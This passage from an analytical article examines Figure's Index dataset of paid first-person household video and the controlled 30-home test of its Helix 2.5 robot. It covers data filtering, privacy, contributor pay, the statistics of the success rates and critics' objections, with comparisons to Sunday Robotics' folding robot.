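where $p_i$ is the share of the hours that show task *i*. If all 373 tasks took up equal time, the effective number would be 373. If washing up took half the time and the other 372 tasks shared the rest equally, it would be about 4. Figure's count of 373 fits both cases.

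Figure's count of 1,146 objects could mean individual items or kinds of object. If it means individual items, the count is surprisingly low. It averages about ten per environment, and people handle more than ten things while cooking one meal. The number makes more sense as a count of kinds, such as mugs, towels and pillows. Index would then cover many kinds of object, but one entry for "towel" could stand for five towels or five thousand, and a towel-folding robot needs experience of many different towels.

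The number of environments is probably the statistic most relevant to Helix 2.5. In the towel experiment from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, demonstrations from 32 places were enough to train a fairly reliable policy for one simple fold. Figure's number works out to 8.6 hours of video per environment, or about 116 environments per 1,000 hours. If an environment is a whole home or workplace, that is quite varied. If the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom of one flat count separately, 1,000 hours might cover only about forty homes.

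These numbers also can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. At 116 new environments per 1,000 hours, 2.6 million hours would contain about 300,000 environments, more than the number of times people had downloaded the app. The same calculation gives almost a million different tasks. More likely, Figure counted what appears in a typical sample of 1,000 hours, and the next sample repeats many of the same homes and tasks. Counts of distinct homes after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours would show how quickly new homes become rarer.

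### From upload to training data

Figure processes the uploads in five stages: filtering, fraud review, removal of near-duplicates, rebalancing and captioning. Automatic filters first check each video's technical quality, its picture quality and whether its content is suitable. Such filters could reject, for example, a corrupted file, a clip too dark to make out the hands, or ten minutes of someone watching television. The app gives contributors feedback in real time, which should help them film better videos.

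Paying for video creates an incentive to cheat, so human analysts then look for deliberate attempts to get around the filters. They audit samples from each user's uploads because one person watching eight hours a day would need almost 15 years to watch a single day's uploads. Checking by user makes sense because someone who has filmed a television screen once, for example, may well have done it many times.

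To find near-duplicates, Figure computes an *embedding* for each video segment. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network produces as a compact description of the content. Segments with similar content get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

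which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Figure doesn't name its measure, but the principle is the same for others.

Suppose each embedding has only three numbers. A video of someone folding a towel in a kitchen gets (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). A video of the same person folding the same towel the next day gets (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). A video of someone cleaning a litter tray gets (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). The similarity between the two towel videos is 0.99, and the similarity between the first towel video and the litter tray video is 0.28. If the dataset already contains the first towel video and the threshold is 0.95, Figure discards the second towel video and keeps the litter tray video.

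How well this works depends on what the embedding represents. If it mostly captures the room, the software may discard a new way of folding because the kitchen resembles one in earlier videos. If it is very sensitive to the camera angle, a contributor could get the same fold accepted again by tilting the phone. Lowering the threshold removes more repetition but also discards more useful variation. Figure doesn't publish its threshold.

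Figure compares each new segment with everything it has already accepted. As the collection grows, an ordinary video of someone washing dishes becomes more likely to resemble an earlier one. Unless contributors keep finding new places and tasks, the share of uploads that Figure accepts should therefore fall over time, making the upload rate a worse guide to how fast the dataset is growing.

The remaining video is still unevenly spread across tasks, because people film whatever they do. Figure sets quotas for the tasks, taking into account how well each video matches the task its contributor selected. If 400 of 1,000 hours showed washing up and the quota were 50, Figure would leave out the other 350. Figure also groups the embeddings into clusters, which can pick up differences the labels miss, such as between folding laundry on a bed and on the floor. Quotas give the company a good deal of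 control over what the network learns from, including the share of the three tested chores. According to 腾讯科技, none of the three exceeds 1.90% of the pretraining data.

Finally, Figure generates text captions for every episode at several levels of detail. A caption for a whole video might be "doing the laundry", with "folding a towel" for one part and "gripping the left corner" for a few seconds of that part. Index therefore contains the text a network would need to connect the word "bowl" with bowls. Whether Helix 2.5 used the captions in training is unknown.

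The captions also make it slightly less clear that Helix 2.5 learned from Index alone. There is too much video to caption by hand, so a vision-language model probably wrote most of the captions, and a network trained on other data may well have produced the embeddings. If Figure trained on the captions, some knowledge from internet pictures and text could have reached Helix 2.5 through them. Using an outside network to choose videos has a much weaker influence, since it affects only which examples the base model gets.

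### How much of it trained Helix 2.5

The 16 million videos are uploads, and Figure may not have accepted all of them. The company doesn't publish how many hours pass all five stages, or how many of those it used for Helix 2.5. If contributors had uploaded 2.6 million hours and a fifth passed, Figure would have about 520,000 hours to train on. If only one hour in fifty passed, it would have 52,000, which is still five times the demonstration data used for *RDT2* but no longer far more than any other dataset.

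Timing further reduces the amount of video Figure could have used. It released Helix 2.5 about three weeks after it announced Index, and had to finish training and testing before then. Much of the video from August and practically all of the video from September probably arrived too late. Koetsier's suggestion that a billion-dollar investment paid off within a month is misleading, because Figure has committed to spend that money on data and computing over the following twelve months, and Helix 2.5 must have learned largely from video that people uploaded before the public launch.

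Figure calls Index the largest useful robot training dataset in the world. Given the upload rate, this may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it without the number of accepted hours.

### Privacy in filmed homes

A first-person video of someone making a bed can also show family photographs, medicines, letters and other people. Figure didn't mention privacy when it announced Index. Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect on 21 January, three months before the test version of the app. It applies to the company's services in general, and the data it covers includes "photos, videos, or recordings of you and/or of your environment". Figure may use these for research and product development and disclose them to its service providers.

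The policy lets Figure keep such recordings indefinitely as long as it has a business purpose, and a buyer of the company could receive the data too, according to ConductAtlas' *Figure AI Privacy Policy*. People in some American states can ask Figure to delete their personal data. The policy lists these rights state by state, so it is of little help to contributors in most of the 108 countries, although local law may give them other rights. Deleting a video also wouldn't undo its effect on a network already trained on it.

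People who appear in a video without having signed up are a harder problem. Figure doesn't knowingly collect data from children under 18 and tells them not to register, but a child can walk through a kitchen while a parent is filming. Housemates, visitors and café guests may not know they are being recorded. A customer who books a contributor at least knows that someone is coming, but other members of the household may not have agreed to the filming.

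Powered by AI's *This startup is betting India’s gig economy can train the world’s robots* reports that India's IT ministry is examining how startups obtain consent when home-service workers film in first person. Human Archive, which collects such video, says it anonymises its data and blurs faces. Figure could do the same without losing much, since a robot doesn't need faces to learn to fold towels. The video would still show the layout of the home and the letters on the table. Figure's general policy allows it to remove identifying information, but doesn't commit it to blurring faces in training videos.

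### Pay, and training a replacement

Figure doesn't publish what it pays per hour. Dividing the $15 million by 16 million videos gives about 94 cents per uploaded video. Based on the two guesses at total hours above, the average is between $2.90 and $5.80 per uploaded hour. People whose videos are accepted may earn considerably more, because the average includes hours that Figure rejected and perhaps hours it hadn't yet paid for. It's also unclear whether the $15 million includes wages for booked visits.

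Other platforms do publish rates. Taskverse's *Important System Update* offers contributors in the United States $14 per approved hour, plus $15 towards a head mount for the phone. A person who films for two hours and has one approved therefore earns $7 per hour of filming, and less once setup and upload time are counted. Mindrift's *Video recording project launching soon* advertises $5 to $15 an hour.

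Actual earnings can be far lower than the advertised rates. Tech Brew's *The next AI gold rush is your laundry pile* describes a Wired reporter who tried several of these platforms and made $21.55 in a week. By contrast, the company Kled says one truck driver earns up to $8,000 a month by filming potholes, which Tech Brew considers far from typical. Neither example involves Figure.

Much of this work happens in poorer countries, where pay that looks low in California can be attractive. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women across India who film themselves doing housework. Demand seems to be growing. Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, has launched a platform for paid first-person video and has three leading AI labs as customers, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026). More competition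 between buyers could raise pay, although the number of people able to film their housework is practically unlimited.

Koetsier also raises the concern that contributors are training the robots that may replace them. People who film themselves doing their own laundry might welcome a robot that does it for them, but cleaners and shelf stackers depend on the work in their videos for income. Figure pays for the recordings but hasn't announced any plan to give contributors a share of what it later earns from the robots.

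Figure describes Index as groundwork for ordering robots as a service. It writes that people come to help clean a house today but "eventually, a robot will do everything for you." Customers can already book household help through Figure's app, and the company could later send a robot instead of a person. Figure has not said what the visiting workers would do if robots replace them.

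## The controlled comparison in 30 unfamiliar homes

To measure how much the Index videos help, Figure trained two policies for each chore, one starting from the base model pretrained on Index and the other from random weights. According to 腾讯科技, everything else was the same: the architecture, the task-specific data, the tests, the optimisation method and the *hyperparameters* (settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size). Each policy attempted its chore 140 times across the 30 homes, for a total of 420 trials with Index pretraining and 420 without.

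The two policies used the same hands, learned from the same demonstrations of the chore and were tested in the same rooms, so differences in these can't explain a gap between them. Such differences are hard to rule out in an ordinary robot demo.

Since 140 trials can't be split evenly across 30 homes, some homes must have hosted more trials of a chore than others. Each policy averaged between four and five attempts per home. Accounts of Figure's write-up give totals for each chore but don't break them down by home, which makes it harder to judge how precise the results are.

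### Homes, objects and resets

爱范儿 reports that Figure left the 30 homes as they were, checked the test toys, towels and bedding against the task-specific data, and then stored them separately.

A mistake in that check would do limited damage to the comparison. If the task-specific data had included a test towel, both policies would have practised on it, which might inflate both scores but wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between them. A test home in Index would be more of a problem, because only one policy learned from Index. Still, a few clips of one Bay Area living room would be unlikely to produce a large gap across 30 homes.

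Before each trial, people scattered toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put down towels without controlling how they lay or creased, and rumpled the bedding, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. Marking a fixed position for every object would have made the trials easier to compare, but a robot could then have succeeded by repeating one memorised movement.

Because each trial used a fresh mess, the two policies never faced exactly the same one. Figure applied the same reset rules to both, and over 140 trials, chance differences in difficulty should largely even out. Bias would not even out if the person scattering the toys made slightly easier messes for the policy they hoped would win.

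Blinding protects against this. 爱范儿 and 智东西 both describe the evaluation as blind, which normally means that the people running or scoring the trials don't know which policy is controlling the robot. Neither explains who was blinded or how. Blinding someone who stands next to the robot, ready to stop it, is much harder than blinding someone who scores a finished bed from a photograph, because a policy that nearly always fails probably looks clumsy within a minute. If one policy ran all morning and the other all afternoon, the staff would soon guess which was which. Switching between policies in a random order would help, but the accounts don't mention the order of the trials.

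### What counts as a finished chore

Figure's headline numbers measure *whole-task success*: a trial counts only if the robot finishes every part of the chore, and there is no partial credit. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* gives the conditions and time limits, from which the totals in the last column follow:

| Chore | What varied | When the chore is finished | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
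| Tidying toys | Shape and material of the toys, furniture, floor, lighting | All 13 to 15 toys are in the basket | 1 minute per toy, so 13 to 15 minutes |
| Folding towels | Size and thickness of the towels, height and friction of the surface | All four towels are folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel, so 12 minutes |
| Making the bed | Bedding material, bed height and frame, space around the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the quilt are in the top third of the bed, and the quilt is spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the quilt, so 4 minutes |

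A towel that the robot folds but leaves on the table counts as a failure. Figure also grades each fold by the distance between the towel's corners, and grades the bedding by its position and alignment.

The time limits are generous by human standards, at least for towels, but they prevent a robot from trying until it gets lucky. A policy that drops a toy, backs away and picks it up on the second attempt can still succeed, but spending ten minutes circling the sofa would exceed the limit.

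If a person had to step in for safety, Figure ended the trial and counted it as a failure. This is the right rule for a test of autonomy, because a robot that someone has to stop hasn't done the chore on its own. Excluding such trials would inflate the success rate. Suppose 20 of the 140 bed-making trials had ended in a safety stop. Leaving them out would raise the success rate from 67% (94 of 140) to 78% (94 of 120).

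The rule makes the score depend partly on the supervisor, because a nervous one may stop a robot that would have recovered by itself. This wouldn't bias the comparison if the supervisor was equally nervous about both policies, which is another reason to want details of the blinding.

Whole-task scoring is demanding, and it also stretches the differences between policies. Suppose a robot deals with each item successfully with probability *q*, and one item doesn't affect the next. With *k* items, the probability of finishing the whole chore is

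$$P = q^k$$

A robot that succeeds with 94% of individual toys therefore clears a room of 14 toys only about 40% of the time, and one that succeeds with 81% does so about 5% of the time. These room-clearing rates match Figure's two results for toys, so the eightfold difference in finished rooms could come from a fairly modest difference per toy.

The same calculation for towels gives 54% per towel without Index pretraining and 89% with it. These figures are only illustrations, because real failures tend to occur together. For example, a safety stop during the second towel also prevents the robot from folding the third and fourth. The true rates per item are therefore probably lower.

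The scoring rule also complicates comparisons with other companies. Sunday Robotics, which is developing a household robot called Memo, reported that its ACT-2 model succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%. 极客公园 points out that each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in the basket. At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. That is still far above Figure's result for towels, but the calculation doesn't account for differences in the rooms, the fabrics or the movements required.

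### The results

With Index pretraining, the robot did much better at all three chores. The counts come from Figure's chart. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts, on the assumption that every trial is independent:

| Chore | Random start | Index pretraining | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140, 9% (5–14%) | 87 of 140, 62% (54–70%) | 54 |
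| Tidying toys | 7 of 140, 5% (2–10%) | 56 of 140, 40% (32–48%) | 35 |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140, 11% (7–18%) | 94 of 140, 67% (59–74%) | 56 |
| All three | 35 of 420, 8% (6–11%) | 237 of 420, 56% (52–61%) | 48 |

A likely reason the robot did worst with toys is the number of items. Picking up a toy is presumably easier than folding a towel, but the robot had 13 to 15 chances to fail at tidying and only four at folding.

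The gap between the two policies' scores is more useful for judging the training recipe than either score alone. Critics of the release have focused on the 183 failures with Index pretraining, which matter a great deal to potential buyers.

Figure gives the success rate without Index pretraining as 9% in its text but 8% in its chart. The chart matches the counts, because 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. The text may use a slightly different count, since one more success would make the rate 8.6%, which rounds to 9%, but this is a guess.

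Press reports therefore differ. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) gives 8%, and most of the other Chinese accounts give 9%. 爱范儿 reports an increase of 522%, which matches a rise from 9% to 56%, but the increase calculated from the counts is 577%. Because the starting rate is so low, a difference of one percentage point changes the ratio a lot, so the gain of 48 percentage points is a better summary.

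### How precise the results are

If Figure ran the same 420 trials again, luck alone would change the number of successes a little. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of an experiment, would include the true rate 95% of the time. The simplest version is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate and *n* the number of trials. For 237 successes in 420 trials, this gives 56.4% plus or minus 4.7 points, or about 52% to 61%. The formula becomes unreliable when the rate is close to zero, so the intervals in the results table use a refinement called the Wilson interval.

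For each chore, the two intervals are far apart. If the trials were independent, luck could not explain the gap.

But the trials aren't independent, because many of them took place in the same home. If a bed stands so close to the wall that the robot can't reach the far side, the robot will fail on the first attempt and probably on the next four for the same reason. We learn a lot about that bedroom from those five failures, but hardly more about bedrooms in general than we would from one. Fresh messes make the attempts less alike, but the layout of the room stays the same.

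Statisticians correct for this with a number called the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of trials per home, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes within one home are. $\rho$ is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. Dividing the total number of trials by *D* gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

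With all three chores combined, each policy made an average of 14 attempts per home. Nobody outside Figure can calculate $\rho$ without the results for each home, but it's possible to try out a few values:

| Similarity within a home, $\rho$ | Equivalent independent trials | Interval for the 56% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49–64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46–67% |
| 1 | 30 | 39–74% |

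A value between 0.1 and 0.3 seems plausible, though that's a guess. The success rate in similar homes could then easily be below 50% or close to two thirds.

Even under the harshest assumption, that each home counts as just one trial per policy, the intervals for the gains stay above zero. The gain of 48 points would have an interval of roughly 28 to 68 points, and the gain for toys, the smallest of the three, would have one of roughly 16 to 54. These calculations don't account for both policies working in the same homes. Comparing the two within each home would probably narrow the intervals, since a cramped bedroom is difficult for both.

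爱范儿 reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, who leads Figure's AI work, emphasise that the robot had successes in all 30 homes. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because even if the robot failed four times out of five in a home, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. Success rates could therefore still have varied widely between homes. It's also unclear whether the robot succeeded at each of the three chores in every home or only at one of them.

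These intervals leave out two other kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from the choice of homes. Figure rented them all in one region, so the statistics apply only to similar homes. A flat in Mumbai or a farmhouse in Wales could be much harder.

The other source of uncertainty is training. Figure used one checkpoint per chore, and repeating the training with different random weights would produce a somewhat different policy. Running one checkpoint 140 times measures that checkpoint more precisely, but it can't show how much the next training run would differ. The accounts don't mention any repeated training runs. Chance is unlikely to have hurt all three randomly initialised policies and helped all three of the others, so this leaves more doubt about the exact size of the gain than about whether there was one.

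### What the comparison isolates

The comparison measures what Index pretraining adds to a fixed set of task-specific data. Both policies learned to fold towels from the same examples, recorded outside the test homes, but only the policy with Index pretraining could usually fold them in an unfamiliar home.

Identical settings don't always make a comparison fair, though, because settings that suit a pretrained network may suit a random one badly. In the one-weight example, the policy that starts at 0.45 gets within about 0.02 of the right answer after one update, while the policy that starts at 0.2 needs three updates to get equally close. If training stopped after one update for both, the second policy would look worse partly because it hadn't finished learning.

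Real networks can have the same problem on a larger scale. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained network often uses small steps and stops early, to avoid erasing what it learned in pretraining. A randomly initialised network usually needs larger steps and more of them. Figure may have trained both policies long enough that this didn't matter, but the accounts don't cover how it chose the settings. Comparing the policies after training each with its own best settings would have removed the doubt.

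A bigger limitation is that the 48 points measure the advantage of Index over no pretraining at all. The test leaves out a vision-language start and pretraining on robot data, and the latter is particularly relevant to whether human video is useful. Figure has recordings from earlier versions of Helix, and a policy pretrained on those would already have learned from the robot's own cameras and joints. It might beat the Index policy, or it might fail in new homes because the recordings come from too few places. Even if an hour of robot data were as useful as a hundred hours of human video, Index could still be the better investment, since human video is so much cheaper to collect. But Figure would need to run that comparison to know how many hours of human video it takes to match an hour of robot data.

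Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model differently. The model learned from several sources at once, and the company removed web data and data from other robots one at a time to see how much each contributed. This shows whether a source adds anything once a model already has the others. Figure's test can't show that for Index, because Index was the only source of pretraining data.

The comparison doesn't show which part of Index helps, either. The gain might come from broad experience of human behaviour or largely from watching a great many people fold towels. Figure says each tested chore makes up no more than 1.90% of Index. If Figure used 52,000 hours, the lower of the two rough guesses for accepted video, a chore at that limit would still have nearly 1,000 hours. To test which explanation is right, Figure could remove every video of the three chores from Index, pretrain again and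 repeat the comparison.

The test also doesn't compare Index with collecting more demonstrations. Both policies used the same amount of task-specific data, so it's unknown how many more demonstrations the randomly initialised policy would need to reach 56%. A company interested only in these three chores could skip Index if twice as many were enough, but not if the policy needed a hundred times as many.

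### The comparison with Helix 02

Figure claims that Helix 2.5, with half the task-specific data, matched a Helix 02 policy. The comparison behind this claim is much less controlled because the two systems differ in several ways, not all of which favour Helix 2.5.

Helix 02 had an advantage because it was trained on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 matched it in 30 unfamiliar homes, which is impressive, and might have done better than Helix 02 if both had been tested at the same site.

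One model started from a vision-language model and the other from Index, and this difference may have favoured either. Figure may also have improved its training methods or become better at recording demonstrations between January and September. When several things change at once, no one can tell from the final score which change mattered.

Training Helix 2.5 on half the data also doesn't establish that it needs less. Figure would have to show that Helix 02 does worse when it gets less data. Suppose Helix 02 succeeded 60% of the time after 100 hours of demonstrations and 58% after 50. A Helix 2.5 policy that reached 60% with 50 hours would then be almost no improvement. If Helix 02 succeeded only 30% of the time after 50 hours, the improvement would be large. To distinguish these cases, Figure would have to report each system's success rate at several amounts of data.

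It's also hard to judge what "comparable" means, because the press accounts give neither the success rate nor the number of trials for Helix 02. If it succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, the 95% interval would run from 39% to 78%, and a wide range of results for Helix 2.5 would be comparable. The accounts refer to one Helix 02 policy and one unnamed task, so it's unknown whether the same saving applies to toys, towels and beds.

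Figure's conclusion that specifying a behaviour now costs half as much is based only on the task-specific data. It leaves out the cost of Index, including the $15 million that Figure had paid contributors by late August. Leaving out that cost is reasonable if Figure goes on to teach its robots hundreds of chores, because all of them would share the same base model. For three chores, pretraining and fine-tuning together almost certainly cost more than collecting twice as many demonstrations would have.

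Physical Intelligence came closer to a controlled test of this question when it compared π0.5 with a version trained on data from the test environment. Figure could run a similar test by fine-tuning Helix 02 on Helix 2.5's task-specific data and testing it in the same 30 homes. That would compare the two starting points under the same conditions and show how much of Helix 02's earlier success depended on training in the room where it was tested.

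## What the footage and outside observers add

Figure ran, scored and reported the 30-home test itself, so outsiders have to take its success counts on trust. On the day of the release, however, Adcock posted about four hours of video of the robot doing chores in the rented homes. Within days, two robotics entrepreneurs publicly criticised the results.

### What the robot does on camera

智东西 describes a clip of each chore. In the tidying clip, staff throw objects around the room, and the robot walks back and forth, picking them up one at a time and putting them in a basket that a person hands to it. It then sets the basket down in a corner. When it misses the last object, it tries again from a different angle. All this takes about a minute and a half. If the clip is uncut and contains the 13 to 15 toys used in the test, the robot takes six or seven seconds per toy, far below the one-minute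 limit. The failed toy trials were therefore probably due less to slowness than to safety stops or toys the robot couldn't find or grip.

In the bed-making clip, the robot straightens the pillows, spreads the quilt and tidies a corner that hangs over the edge. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* explains that the robot has to walk round the bed to grip the other corner, and that the furniture determines which way it can go.

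The robot spreads out, folds and smooths each towel with hardly a mistake. But it takes over five minutes to do four towels, or about 80 seconds each. A person would probably need less than a minute for all four.

When the robot fails to pick up an object or lift the quilt, it steps back, repositions itself and tries again.

A second attempt requires little sophistication, because the policy constantly receives new camera images and can reach again if the toy is still on the floor. Changing the angle or stance is more impressive, since repeating the same movement would often miss again. The robot may have learned this from people in the Index videos or from operators who recovered from mistakes in the task-specific demonstrations. Footage of the policy without Index pretraining would help to tell which, because that policy learned from the same demonstrations.

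### What selected footage can establish

A video of a finished bed proves that the robot can make a bed if nobody was controlling it remotely, which viewers can't check. Four hours of footage from 30 homes make it implausible that Figure just filmed one lucky attempt in one carefully prepared room.

But the footage can't show how often the robot succeeds. At five minutes each, the 87 successful towel trials would last more than seven hours, so Figure could have filled the whole four-hour video with successes. The video also averages only eight minutes per home, while the policies with Index pretraining made an average of 14 attempts in each.

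Two months earlier, Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, had complained about robot videos in general. He says in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) that outsiders often don't know how many attempts a demonstration took or under what conditions it was filmed. Figure published its number of attempts and its conditions, so this complaint applies more to the footage than to the test. Outsiders would still need videos of all 420 trials, including failures, to check the count.

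The homes themselves may also have been easier than average. Li Yuan, who covered the release for 极客公园, says critics of earlier Helix videos complained that the robot always worked in a well-lit show flat. Li thought the new footage still looked a lot like 30 of them, though the article calls the result impressive progress. Good lighting is probably the smaller concern, since changes in lighting hurt performance far less than changes in position in the simulated tests of other robot policies. A rented home without its usual occupants also has less clutter on the floor and no children or cats walking past during the trial. The success rate in occupied homes could well be lower than 56%.

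### Zhao's objection: useful work needs reliability

Zhao wrote in response to Helix 2.5 that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability, and that the robot fails nearly half the time, having succeeded in 237 of 420 trials. 极客公园 adds that a home may contain fragile objects, children and pets, so people can't necessarily leave a robot unsupervised just because it sometimes finishes a chore.

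This is a serious objection for a buyer, who saves little work if they have to check every bed and remake a third of them. Salvador (2026) similarly concludes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the results leave "a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work".

A robot can also be reliable without generalising to new homes. According to *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια* (Nikitas, 2026), the French company Gobano Robotics reports a 99.5% success rate for a robot that folds towels in an industrial laundry. Figure attempted a different problem, and pretraining improved its results even though its success rate was low.

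Zhao is also a competitor, since his company, Sunday, has a wheeled robot called Memo that is meant for homes too. He has clashed with Figure before, when he asked why Helix 02 handled only plastic tableware on camera and Adcock replied with a video of it handling glass. But Sunday had taken the same position before Helix 2.5 came out. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), which Sunday published in July, argues that a robot with 60% reliability at every task may be less useful than one that does a few valuable tasks reliably. This argument favors Sunday's own approach, since the company has concentrated on laundry.

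### Ensslen's objection: imitation doesn't generalise

Nikolai Ensslen co-founded and used to run the motion-control company Synapticon, and he is now developing humanoid robots. He praised Figure for publishing its success rate, but argued that the numbers prove that imitation learning doesn't generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so a 44% failure rate means that Helix 2.5 hasn't generalised at all.

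This definition confuses reliability with generalisation. A robot that failed 44% of the time in the room where it was trained would be unreliable, but that failure rate wouldn't measure how well it copes with new rooms. To measure generalisation, researchers need to compare its success rates in familiar and unfamiliar places.

Sunday did this with its folding robot. The company pretrained versions of its model on different amounts of human data, gave each the same further training, and tested them in both kinds of place. Each version made 50 attempts in each kind of place, with these numbers of successes:

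| Pretraining data used | Successes in familiar conditions | Successes in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| About an eighth | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| A quarter | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Half | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| All | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Without pretraining, the robot was excellent where it had trained and nearly useless elsewhere, which is the failure Ensslen has in mind. With all the pretraining data, the gap disappeared, although 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as 93%. Sunday collected its human data with sensor gloves. If its result holds up, a system that learned largely from human demonstrations can generalise, at least for folding clothes. According to IT之家, Sunday's robots also practise on their own and correct their mistakes, so the result isn't purely about imitation.

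The accounts of Figure's test don't give Helix 2.5's success rate in the places where Figure collected its task-specific data, which would be the equivalent of the "familiar" column. If that rate is 60%, performance drops very little in a new home, and the model's main problem is reliability. If it is 95%, performance drops a lot, and Ensslen's criticism is much stronger.

There is a good theoretical reason to worry about imitation learning. Training reduces errors in the situations that appear in the demonstrations. A small mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstrator was in, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each second of slipping into such a situation and can never recover. Its chance of getting through a five-minute chore is

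$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

If the robot recovered from four out of five slips, its chance would rise to 55%, and if it recovered from 99 out of 100, to 97%. The repeated grasps and changes of stance in the footage are relevant to Ensslen's objection because they show that the robot can recover from at least some of its mistakes.

Figure's controlled comparison is also evidence against the broad version of his claim, that learning from demonstrations rules out generalisation. Both policies learned each chore from the same demonstrations, yet pretraining raised the success rate in new homes from 8% to 56%.

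A narrower criticism, still unanswered, is that Helix 2.5 may cope with new homes only because Index covers many similar ones, and may fail in situations unlike anything in its training. 极客公园 suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 has raised expectations for handling such situations, because it can attempt an unfamiliar task, learn from the result and correct its approach. Thirty broadly similar homes in one region can't show whether Helix 2.5 could do anything comparable.

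### How well the robot handles each item

Figure's strict scoring makes the robot look less capable than it would to someone watching it fold one towel. If success with each item were independent of the others, the robot's results would correspond to success rates of about 89% per towel and 94% per toy.

Under the same assumption, a failed tidying trial would leave only one or two toys outside the basket on average, which many parents would be happy with. Whole-task scoring gives that trial the same score as one in which the robot knocked over a lamp and a supervisor had to stop it.

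However, successes within a trial are probably not independent. A slippery table makes all four towels harder to fold, and a narrow gap beside the sofa can put several toys out of reach. Suppose the robot folded 95% of towels in three quarters of the homes but only 44% in the rest. It would finish all four towels in 62% of trials, as in Figure's test, but would fold 82% of towels overall.

The published totals allow an even wider range:

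| Chore | Every failed trial loses all items | Items are independent | Every failed trial loses one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four towels | 62% per towel | 89% | 91% |
| 14 toys | 40% per toy | 94% | 96% |

The low figures are unrealistic, since a robot that fails to clear a room has usually picked up something. What Figure should do next depends on how the failures are distributed. If they are spread evenly across homes, the robot needs better grasping everywhere, but if they are concentrated in a few, it needs to learn what is different about those homes. Figure grades the quality of individual folds, so it probably has the records to find out which is the case.

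Helix 2.5's per-item results are also far from Zhao's standard. Assuming the robot succeeds or fails with each item independently, it would have to succeed with 99.6% of toys to clear 95% of rooms with 14 toys. That would require cutting its failure rate per toy about seventeenfold. To reach 95% on the towel chore, it would have to cut its failure rate per towel about ninefold.

### Why Sunday's 99% isn't directly comparable

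Sunday's 99.1% is a success rate for single garments, so it is closer to Helix 2.5's rate of roughly 89% per towel than to its 56% for whole chores. Sunday's rate is still much higher, but several other conditions differ too.

Sunday tested nine types of garment, including T-shirts, trousers and blouses. Towels weren't among them, although the company also shows a clip of Memo folding one. A towel should be easier to fold than most of these garments because it has no sleeves or legs. But Figure's humanoid has to balance on two legs. 腾讯科技 reports Figure's argument that wheeled robots need open floor to move and turn, while a humanoid has to work in tight spaces.

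Time limits could change the comparison a lot. Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, and a tenth of its successful folds took longer than about 3 minutes 14 seconds. If Sunday had applied Figure's limit of three minutes to every garment, Memo's success rate would have been at most 89%. That matches Figure's estimated rate per towel only by coincidence, and Memo might have worked faster under a deadline. If Figure's limit is instead 12 minutes for all four towels together, Memo would usually have enough time to fold four garments.

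Both companies also organised their own tests. Sunday fixed its grading rules in advance, had a second annotator review every grade and put all the evaluation videos online, so outsiders can check its count more easily than Figure's. Sunday's definition of success is fairly generous about neatness, since a fold with edges more than two inches out of line loses one of five stars but still counts as a success. However, 98.3% of successful folds received four or five stars.

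周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Sunday also spent more than 4,400 hours testing Memo's folding on over 2,000 garments before sending the robot to customers. ACT-2 is probably more reliable at folding than Helix 2.5, but these numbers don't show how much of the difference comes from pretraining and how much from this later work.

### Use in homes since September

Sunday has since placed Memo with 20 families from its waiting list. Over several weeks in the autumn, according to 周, the robot folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions without a hardware failure. It worked without teleoperation 99.8% of the time, and the average human intervention lasted less than three minutes.

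Share of time is a much more lenient measure than Figure's whole-task success. At the average speed from Sunday's July test, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is roughly nine minutes, which could be three long interventions or seventeen half-minute ones. Figure counts a trial as failed if it needs a safety intervention, and by that rule seventeen interventions could mean that as many as 14% of the sessions failed. Sunday also updated Memo's software about once a week during the programme, whereas Figure kept its checkpoints fixed. Even so, families using a robot for weeks provide evidence that Figure's rented homes can't, because the families choose the laundry and live with the results.

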